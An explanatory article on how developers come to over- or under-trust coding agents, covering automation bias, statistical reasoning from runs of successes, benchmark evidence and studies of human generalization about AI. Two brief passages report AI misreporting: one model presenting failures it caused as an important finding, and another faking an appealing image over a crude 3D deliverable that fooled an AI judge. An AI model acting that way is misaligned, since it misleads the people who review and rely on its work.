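# How developers infer general competence in coding agents from memorable successes

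## What does it mean to trust a coding agent too much?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs the code of a software project over many steps, with limited human direction. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the project's tests and returns the result.

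Developers have to decide how much of a coding agent's work to check. Checking everything can take as long as doing the job by hand, but mistakes in unchecked work can end up in the project. Developers decide largely by what they believe about the agent, and those beliefs come mostly from what they have seen it do and what other people report. A developer trusts an agent too much when they think it is more likely to do a particular task correctly than it really is. This mistake is hard to notice because nobody can look up the agent's actual chance of success on that task.

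### From instruction to merge

Take an invented task. A website lets its customers change their password, but a customer who does so stays logged in on every other device, so a thief with a stolen phone keeps access. A developer wants a password change to end all other sessions. The code sits in a repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history. The job then goes roughly like this:

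1. The developer writes the instruction, and decides whether to let the agent start at once. Copilot users can ask for a plan first and approve it or comment on it before the agent writes any code, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). A wrong idea about where the site stores its sessions takes one sentence to correct at this stage.

2. The agent searches for the files that deal with passwords and sessions, reads them and edits several. The developer can watch and interrupt, or go and do something else.

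3. The agent runs the test suite, the automated checks that run a project's code and report whether it behaves as specified. If a test fails, the agent reads the error, edits again and reruns the tests. Some tools ask permission before each command, and the developer decides whether to read the command before agreeing. In the auto mode with which Claude Code's terminal sessions now start, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains.

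4. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the project. The developer can read every changed line, try logging in from two devices, or read only the agent's summary. There is a separate decision about workflows, the scripts that build and test a project on GitHub's machines, sometimes with access to its secret keys. By default they do not run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises inspecting the changes first. Since March 2026 administrators have been able to remove that step for the sake of faster feedback, "despite the risks", in the words of GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

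5. A reviewer decides how closely to read. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task, so a second reviewer has to look. Under GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that approval can come from an AI reviewer if an administrator allows it. The option is off by default, and administrators can confine it to chosen files.

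6. A maintainer, meaning a person responsible for the project, decides whether to merge the pull request, that is, to accept it into the main code. They can look again or go by the checks that other people have made.

An administrator can make some of these decisions in advance. Removing the workflow button, or letting an AI reviewer approve pull requests, determines how closely people will look at hundreds of changes that nobody has requested yet. To make that choice, the administrator needs a general opinion of the agent, whereas the developer with one pull request open needs to judge only how well it handles sessions and passwords.

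### What access to the repository adds

Earlier coding assistants suggested a line or a function at the cursor. The suggestion did nothing until the developer accepted it, and it was usually short enough to read.

An agent with access to the repository makes coordinated edits across many files, and a change that looks right in one file may depend on a mistake in another. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can also run any command the user could run from the terminal. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the edits, but these copies do not cover databases, outside services or deployments. If the agent cleared the session records in the live database while testing a fix, every customer would be logged out, and restoring the files would not bring the records back.

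Coding agents do much of their work out of the developer's sight. Copilot's cloud agent works "independently in the background", according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. The developer comes back to a finished pull request without having seen which assumptions the agent made or which tests it altered.

V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, ask what evidence a developer should want for the same small patch with and without review. If the developer reads the patch before accepting it, the patch has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will probably notice if it does not. If the agent commits the patch without review, the severity of a failure becomes the main concern, because a subtle error may stay hidden until the software breaks in use. The agent's consistency also matters more, since it will make the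 next such decision unsupervised. Their framework is conceptual, and they ran no experiment. In their example, the patch is equally likely to be right in both cases, but skipping the review makes sense only if that likelihood is high enough.

### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which with a coding agent means delegating a task or accepting a result without independent checks.

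Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect whether people rely on a machine. Someone short of time may rely on a machine they doubt, and someone sure of their own skill may ignore a machine they think well of. Lee and See also separate trust, as an attitude, from the beliefs that underlie it. For coding agents, it is convenient to treat trust simply as a belief about how likely the agent is to do a given task correctly, because that belief can be compared with a success rate.

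Calibration is the match between trust and the agent's actual reliability on the task in question. Overtrust is trust above that reliability, and undertrust is trust below it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley had named the resulting behaviours in 1997, calling over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse".

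Whether a developer trusts an agent too much depends on the task. Suppose a developer believes that an agent has a 90% chance of getting any task right. The success rates below are invented.

| Task | Actual success rate | Developer's trust | Failures expected in 100 tries | Failures that occur | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a function throughout the project | 99% | 90% | 10 | 1 | Undertrust |
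| Change how login sessions end | 81% | 90% | 10 | 19 | Overtrust |

The two rates average 90%, so a developer who assigned equal numbers of each task would see the agent fail one time in ten overall, as expected. The developer could feel well calibrated for months while being wrong about both kinds of work. This trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, the degree to which trust applies to a system's separate functions rather than to the system as a whole.

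Whether the error matters depends on how long a check takes and how much time a missed fault would waste. If p is the chance of success, L the time lost to a missed fault and c the time a check takes, then checking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L is greater than c. (This optimistically assumes that the check always finds the fault.) Suppose checking the session change takes an hour and a missed fault takes eight hours to repair. The developer, who puts the chance of success at 90%, expects to lose 0.8 hours by not checking, and so skips the check. At the true rate of 81%, the expected loss is 1.52 hours, so the check would have been worthwhile. For the renaming, suppose a check takes six minutes and a missed fault takes three hours to repair. The developer expects to lose 18 minutes by not checking, and so checks every time, but the true expected loss is under two minutes, less than the check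 takes.

People can also rely too much on a machine without trusting it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction despite having better evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty students ran a simple flight simulation, following a moving target with a joystick while monitoring gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid made mistakes but the gauges and map never did. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared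 with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

When Skitka's team asked the students afterwards how often the aid's instructions had been right, the average answer was about 82%. The true figure was 94%, so the students underestimated the aid and still followed it into most of its errors. Using it was reasonable, since the group with the aid gave about 89 correct responses in 100, against 84 for the group without it. Professionals have more to lose than students in a simulation, but a review of the empirical studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), found that complacency, the related failure to keep watching an automated system while busy with other tasks, affects experts as well as novices. It also found that simple practice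 does not cure it.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of trust

Software companies can count how many of an assistant's suggestions developers accept, and some researchers have used that share to measure trust. In their critical review *On the need to rethink trust in AI assistants for software development* (January 2026), Baltes, Speith and colleagues argue that this is a mistake that comes from a wider neglect of the concept of trust. They searched 2,670 papers from five leading software engineering conferences and journals, covering 2022 to 2024. Fifty-eight mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of those defined it, and one used an established model of trust.

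Some of the 58 may mention trust only in passing, so the low count may make the field look a little worse than it is. In a second, more informative search, Baltes and colleagues took the top results on trust in several disciplines and read the papers that qualified. In information systems research, 20 of the 24 papers built on an existing model of trust, while only one of the 13 in software engineering did so explicitly.

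Baltes and colleagues argue against using acceptance as a measure of trust, starting from Lee and See's distinction between the two. Acceptance is something people do, and a deadline, the kind of task or the lack of an alternative can change it without changing trust. Many developers say they distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway. Even if acceptance did follow trust perfectly, it would not show whether the trust was deserved. A team that accepts nine suggestions in ten may be using a good tool sensibly or a bad one carelessly, and the usage log would look the same. Baltes and colleagues also point out that some of the research equating trust with adoption or acceptance has co-authors at companies that profit from adoption, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

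They add a problem peculiar to software teams, which they call trust laundering. A developer who has little confidence in a piece of generated code accepts it anyway, trusting the tests or the reviewers to catch any fault. Incentives encourage this, since developers get credit for finished tasks now, while faults tend to surface later and become someone else's problem. In the password example, the developer could rely on the reviewer, the reviewer on the tests and the maintainer on both, and the change would reach the main code without anyone thinking highly of the agent.

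Baltes and colleagues allow that acceptance rates may still work as a stand-in for trust when researchers compare two ways of presenting suggestions, or two groups who see the same ones. Questionnaires have the opposite weakness, since they record an attitude but miss the moment when a person takes a risk. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones. That is good evidence about what reviewers say, but given the results from Skitka's students, it would be rash to conclude that these reviewers also let fewer faults through. Answering that question would take experiments on reviewers.

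### "It did that impressive thing, so it can do this"

Few developers arrive at a figure like 90% by counting. More often, they generalize from a single success. For example, an agent finds in one evening a bug that the team had hunted for a week. On Monday, the developer gives the agent the password task and skims the result, implicitly assuming that because it found the bug, it can do this task too.

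That sentence contains two steps. The developer goes from one performance to a general quality ("it is a good programmer"), and then from that quality to a new task. Lee and See describe the first step in their account of the basis of trust. People start with what the automation has done and infer qualities of the automation itself. From then on, they trust the agent rather than its particular actions. Functional specificity is lost in the second step, when the developer uses a single number for trust in both the renaming and the sessions.

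The two tasks may have little in common. A developer can tell that the bug is fixed when the program stops crashing. A mistake in the password change can go unnoticed, because the customer sees a success message even though the stolen phone is still logged in.

The developer's conclusion may still be true, since an agent that can trace an obscure bug may well handle sessions too. Baltes and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between well-grounded trust, which matches the agent's real ability, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Someone who reasons from one striking success can reach the right level of trust by luck. The success is some evidence, but how strongly it applies to the password task depends on how similar the two tasks are and on how many failed bug hunts the developer never heard about.

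## How much does a run of successes say about the next task?

Suppose the developer with the password task has more to go on than one bug. Over a month, the agent has changed how login sessions work ten times, and the developer has checked all ten changes thoroughly and found nothing wrong. Evidence from experience rarely gets better than this, since the tasks are alike and the developer has neither forgotten nor misjudged any of them. (The ten changes are invented, as are the numbers in the examples that follow.)

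### Ten out of ten

The agent has some true success rate p on this kind of task. The usual neutral starting point is a uniform prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the first try. For a given p, the chance of ten straight successes is p¹⁰, so ten successes make high values of p far more likely than low ones. Scaling p¹⁰ so that the total probability is one gives the updated distribution, or posterior, 11p¹⁰. Its average is 11/12, or about 92%, which is also the probability that the eleventh change will succeed.

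The posterior is spread widely around that average. The probability that the true rate lies below some value x is x¹¹, which is about 5% when x is 0.76, so there is still a one in twenty chance that the agent fails on roughly a quarter of these tasks or more. An agent with a true rate of 81%, the figure used earlier for the session change, would succeed ten times in a row about 12% of the time. If eight teams each tried that agent on ten tasks, about one team on average would have a perfect record to report.

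Starting with a more optimistic prior changes little here. A uniform prior implies an expected success rate of 50% before the first try, which may seem too low for a modern agent. If the developer instead expected 80%, with the confidence of having already seen eight successes and two failures, ten more successes would raise the expectation to 90% and put the 5th percentile at 77%.

By the rule of three, an agent that has completed n tries without a failure could plausibly still have a failure rate as high as 3/n. This is because an agent with failure rate q has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of succeeding on all n tries, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. The rule is accurate for long runs but rough for short ones. For ten tries it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

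| Successes without a failure | Expected success rate | 5th percentile | Highest plausible failure rate (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 22% | Too few tries |
| 10 | 92% | 76% | 30% |
| 30 | 97% | 91% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 3% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 99% | 1% |

Most developers will never check 300 similar changes, so they can hardly tell from their own experience alone whether an agent fails once in a hundred tries or once in thirty.

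Whether to check a single change depends only on the expected success rate. If a check takes an hour and a missed fault takes eight, checking the session change saves time on average when that rate is below 87.5%. Ten successes out of ten give an expected rate of 92%, so the developer can reasonably skip the eleventh check. Skipping every check from then on is a different decision, because there is a 23% chance that the true rate is below 87.5%, and a developer who has stopped checking will be slow to find out.

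### What the developer remembers

Most developers remember roughly how an agent has done but keep no list of its results. Suppose the agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, and the developer remembers half of the successes, because they were impressive, but only a tenth of the failures, because fixing them was dull. The developer then remembers 30 successes and 4 failures, a success rate of 88%.

The distortion depends only on how much more memorable successes are than failures. If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, its true odds of success are 1.5 to 1. A developer who remembers half of the successes and a tenth of the failures is five times as likely to remember a success, so the remembered odds are 7.5 to 1, or 88%. More experience does not help. After 1,000 tasks, the developer would remember 300 successes and 40 failures, which is still 88%, and would feel surer of it. Even after 100 tasks,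 the 30 successes and 4 failures remembered would look conclusive to anyone who mistook them for a fair sample, since an agent with a 60% success rate would get 30 or more out of 34 only about once in 3,000 times.

Memory can also make developers trust an agent too little. If failures are more memorable, perhaps because one took the website down, a developer might remember a tenth of the successes and half of the failures. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would then seem to succeed 23% of the time. A written record removes both distortions, provided it includes the unremarkable results too.

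Even a complete and honest log counts unnoticed failures as successes. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and the developer notices half of its failures, the log will show a 90% success rate.

### Different and longer tasks

An accurate success rate can also mislead when the work changes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of small changes and 40% of changes that cut across several modules, the separate parts of a project. During a trial, a team gives it nine small changes for every cross-module one and sees a success rate of 89.5%. Encouraged, the team starts using the agent for its ordinary workload, which is half small changes and half cross-module ones. The success rate falls to 67.5%, although the agent has not changed.

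Teams can easily drift into assigning an agent bigger jobs, because good results on small ones are a natural reason to do so. But they learned very little about the bigger jobs from the trial. If one task in ten is a cross-module change, a trial of twenty tasks would include only two, and the agent has a 16% chance of getting both right.

Errors also compound over longer jobs. If a job has 20 steps, the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, and any mistake spoils the result, the whole job has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of succeeding. A developer who watched the agent one step at a time would see it succeed 19 times in 20, and might be surprised when most of its unattended jobs failed. To have a 90% chance of finishing the job, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. By the rule of three, a developer would need to see about 600 steps in a row without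 a mistake to establish a rate that high.

This calculation is often too pessimistic because it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs them. Coding agents run tests and correct themselves. If the agent in the example caught and fixed half of its mistakes, the job would succeed 60% of the time. Mistakes may also cluster in certain jobs. At the extreme, an agent might misunderstand one job in twenty and get every step wrong, but do the others perfectly. Its success rate would then be 95% both per step and per job.

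### Why one hard success still counts

An agent's success at other programming tasks is also evidence of how well it will handle session changes, although only session changes have been counted so far. A programmer who can trace an obscure bug is usually better than average at other programming, and there is good evidence that AI models are similar.

The evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a common scoring method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then tried to reproduce the scores using a single number for each model's capability. Their formula is

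score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α at 2, the same model would score 88% on a benchmark one unit easier.

A single capability number per model predicted benchmark scores well. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy, because Ho and colleagues had fitted the formula to the same scores. They also compared the capability numbers with a separate measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success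 rate, and R² was 0.85. Predictions from individual benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62, and those from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average. A few successes on varied work are therefore probably better evidence of an agent's general competence than the same number on one kind of task.

How far the bug hunt should change the developer's mind about the password task depends on how many bugs the agent tried. Suppose there are only two kinds of agent, and the developer thinks them equally likely. Strong agents find 60% of hard bugs and get 90% of session changes right, while weak agents find 10% and get 50% right. Before the bug hunt, the developer should put the chance of a correct session change at 70%.

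| What the developer learns | Chance that the agent is strong | Chance of a correct session change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 70% |
| It tried one bug and found it | 86% | 84% |
| It tried five bugs and found at least one | 71% | 78% |
| It tried five bugs and found exactly one | 19% | 58% |

One success on one try should raise a developer's estimate of the agent's chance of success on the next task by 14 percentage points, even though finding bugs and ending sessions are different tasks. If the agent found only one bug out of five, the developer should trust it less than before, because a strong agent would usually have found more. A developer who hears only about the success will mistakenly trust the agent more.

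The benchmark evidence is also limited. Ho and colleagues used average scores, so their results show that a model that does well on one set of tasks tends to do well on others, but not which individual tasks it will fail. Some of the correlation probably also comes from the wide range of models, since an old model trails a new one at nearly everything. Specialities matter more among models of similar overall strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability number predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the same method to current models, provides a more recent example. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A developer choosing between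 them by general reputation would pick the one with the lower coding score, though the difference is small.

### Work without a clear right answer

A more serious objection is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, developers may learn little from benchmarks about work that needs judgement, even if abilities correlate well across those benchmarks. Their own evidence is about AI research. They had agents carry out open-ended research projects and write papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected".

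Results from ordinary office work are similar. Epoch AI, the research organization behind the capabilities index, tested models on its own staff's tasks and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A follow-up that included newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026),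 found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

Software development includes some work that is easy to verify and some that is a matter of judgement. A developer can easily check whether a password change ends the user's other sessions, once they think to try it. A string of fixed bugs is weaker evidence about qualities that have to be judged, such as how easy the new code will be for colleagues to maintain.

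### What the Remote Labor Index adds

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests how far ability carries over to many kinds of paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). It has 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. The fields include architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and vote on each project. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, reports a 94.4% rate of agreement among evaluators.

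The RLI is relevant to coding agents partly because it tests models inside tools that developers use. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's models work inside Claude Code and OpenAI's inside Codex CLI, with the added ability to operate graphical programs. The test therefore shows how coding agents perform on work that is mostly not coding.

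The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. It has since reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% | 17.9% |

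The four models rank in the same order on FrontierCode and the RLI, as one would expect if a common ability contributes to both, though four models are too few to prove much. The relative gaps between models differ across the two benchmarks. Fable 5.2 is 3.6 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode but scores almost twice as high on the RLI. Developers also cannot infer a model's level on one kind of work directly from its level on another. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, but 20.8% on freelance projects.

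These results are evidence of the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe, but they fit poorly with the claim that it is growing. A model at 98% on a benchmark has almost no room to improve, while the best RLI score has risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year. The RLI is also an imperfect test of open-ended work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on it to track real usefulness, but note that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained.

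The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge passed far too many projects from two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.33%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover the mismatch. A developer who learned to check code by spotting the mistakes of older agents may likewise pass too much of what newer ones produce.

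Developers also tend to judge a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. This works reasonably well in coding, and the Center accepts that longer coding tasks are harder for AI. But across the RLI's projects, the models did no worse on work that had taken the professionals longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The formula from Ho and colleagues supports the argument that an agent that has done a hard task can surely do an easier one, but it measures difficulty by how AI models score. A developer who goes by human effort may be wrong about which of two tasks is easier for the agent.

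## How do people judge an AI's abilities from a few examples?

Nobody can try an agent on every task before deciding what to give it, so people watch it do a few and guess how it will do on the others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. A person starts with a belief about how an AI will do on one question, sees its answer to a different question, and revises the belief. The developer who saw the agent find a bug and then expected it to get the password change right was following such a rule without putting it into words.

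### How a better model can do worse

People then act on the revised belief by deciding what to delegate. One simple possibility, which Vafa and colleagues use as an example, is that a person gives the AI every question on which their belief exceeds some threshold, such as 90%. The AI's results then depend on what people think of it as well as on what it can do. Its performance on the questions people choose is

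Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where f is the model and x is a question. The term h(x | f) is the share of question x among all the questions that people give to that model, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. The sum runs over all possible questions.

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so a model that correctly answers everything another model does, and more, can never score lower. This is no longer guaranteed when people choose the questions, because their choices also depend on which model they are using.

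Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who tries the first model sees that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. A user who tries the second concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are 30 questions of each kind (an invented number), the first model gets 30 out of 30 right and the second gets 60 out of 90.

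The second user gets twice as many right answers but also believes 30 wrong ones. The weaker model is better only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is often true of code that nobody will check.

### What people infer from one answer

To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

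In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most pairs changed no beliefs, so people evidently do not take every success as a sign of general ability. For the main survey, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to pick out pairs that were likely to change beliefs, and used those pairs more often. The full set of judgments therefore overstates how often people generalize.

When people's beliefs changed, the changes were fairly predictable. Given one pair that shifted people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which had shifted them 81% of the time. Some of the shifts were mistakes. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, which it got wrong.

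Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's beliefs matched the models' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the comparison for increasingly cautious users. For a user who delegates only when at least 99% sure, confidence in a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as doubt about a right one.

| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
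| Alpaca 7B (small) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 (most capable) | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for the least cautious users and worst for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The reversal appears only at the strictest thresholds, and the final gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is 0.013. The beliefs were BERT's predictions of what people would think, and the survey had asked people about an unnamed model. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. Judging from the figures, the average belief on those questions was a little over 60% for both models. A user who insisted on 99% would not have delegated any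 question at that level of belief.

The models are also old, as GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current coding agents are far more capable. Participants were not selected for software knowledge, and they saw only one answer before revising each belief, whereas a developer may have months of experience with an agent. The survey therefore provides stronger evidence that people generalize in a structured way than it does about how much developers overtrust current agents.

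### Beliefs that follow the AI from task to task

A more recent experiment, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), tested the same idea over a longer series of answers. In it, 240 American adults worked with one simulated assistant, scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

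Participants carried part of their belief about the AI from one task to the next. If someone's belief was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next. People who rated the AI more highly let it answer more often. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability let it answer less often.

Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. A single capability number predicts much of how real models score across benchmarks, so a good performance on one task should raise expectations for another at least a little. Participants could not have known that a script had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task.

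*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) provides clearer evidence of a mistake. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and still did after seeing evidence to the contrary.

When asked, developers make finer distinctions. In the survey for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 33 responses described small or simple tasks as suitable for agents and one described them as unsuitable, but respondents did not say the same of complex tasks. Seven responses called vague or open-ended tasks unsuitable, and none called them suitable. These are stated opinions, and a developer who holds them might still give an agent a complex task after a week of good results.

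### Judging difficulty by human standards

People who generalize from one task to another need some idea of which tasks are harder. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that they borrow it from their experience of other people, and call this human projection. In their model,

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At 0 a person sees correctly what the AI finds hard, and at 1 they assume that it struggles with whatever people struggle with.

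Projection matters because a success on a hard task is stronger evidence of ability than a success on an easy one. Suppose strong programmers find 60% of hard bugs and weak ones find 10%, while strong programmers get 99% of easy changes right and weak ones 90%. Finding a hard bug multiplies the odds that a programmer is strong by six, but getting an easy change right multiplies them by only 1.1. Failure is stronger evidence when the task is easy. Missing a hard bug cuts the odds to a little under half, while botching an easy change cuts them to a tenth. This reasoning is sound for people, but it goes wrong for an AI to the extent that different tasks are hard for the AI.

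Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each problem was for humans by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and did about as well on problems people found hard as on ones they found easy.

The researchers then paid 911 participants for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's answers. Participants gave it about a 90% chance of answering correctly on the problems that were easiest for people and 65% on the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. Another 222 participants predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply as the problems got harder.

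In the second part of the experiment, participants predicted ChatGPT's answer to a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and predicted again. The researchers estimated that a success on a hard problem raised participants' belief that ChatGPT would answer correctly by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Some of the 13 points may come from the similarity between the two problems, since participants were always predicting the answer to a hard problem.

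A developer who assumes that tasks hard for people are also hard for agents will be especially impressed when an agent finds a bug that the whole team couldn't, and will expect it to handle an ordinary change to login sessions easily. Human difficulty is probably a better guide in programming than it was for ChatGPT's mathematics, but it is little help in predicting whether the agent will think of the stolen phone.

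### Does experience correct the mistake?

Dreyfuss and Raux also gave 117 people a chance to learn from feedback. Participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, and after each one they found out whether their pick had succeeded. Humans succeeded 78% of the time on blue tasks, which were easy for people, and 23% of the time on green ones. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both, so the best policy was to choose the person for blue tasks and the AI for green.

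Half of the participants worked with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, and the rest with a "black box" that had no human touches. When they made a final choice for ten tasks of each colour, 34% of the first group gave the AI all 20 tasks, compared with 15% of the second. 55% of the first group and 73% of the second chose the best policy. Coding agents generally have names and talk with their users, so they resemble the first version more than the second. However, the groups were small, and participants had little reason to notice the mistake, because giving the AI all 20 tasks would lead to about 13 successes on average, compared with about 14 under the best policy.

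A later experiment found much weaker signs of projection. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, which ranged from a chain of three boxes to a branching layout of seven. Participants saw one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

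More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids differed little by whether the tool had failed on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents), and the gap could be due to chance. On a questionnaire, however, failures on simple diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than failures on complex ones did, a sign of some projection that was not clear in the bids.

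The two experiments may conflict less than they appear to. Dreyfuss and Raux revealed a single result, whereas Anthis and colleagues showed ten and then summarized them, including the percentage of errors. People who see a success rate may pay less attention to which tasks went wrong. The diagrams also covered a much narrower range of difficulty than the mathematics problems, which ran from fourth grade to the end of high school. If the summary made the difference, a team could counteract projection by keeping a tally of successes and errors.

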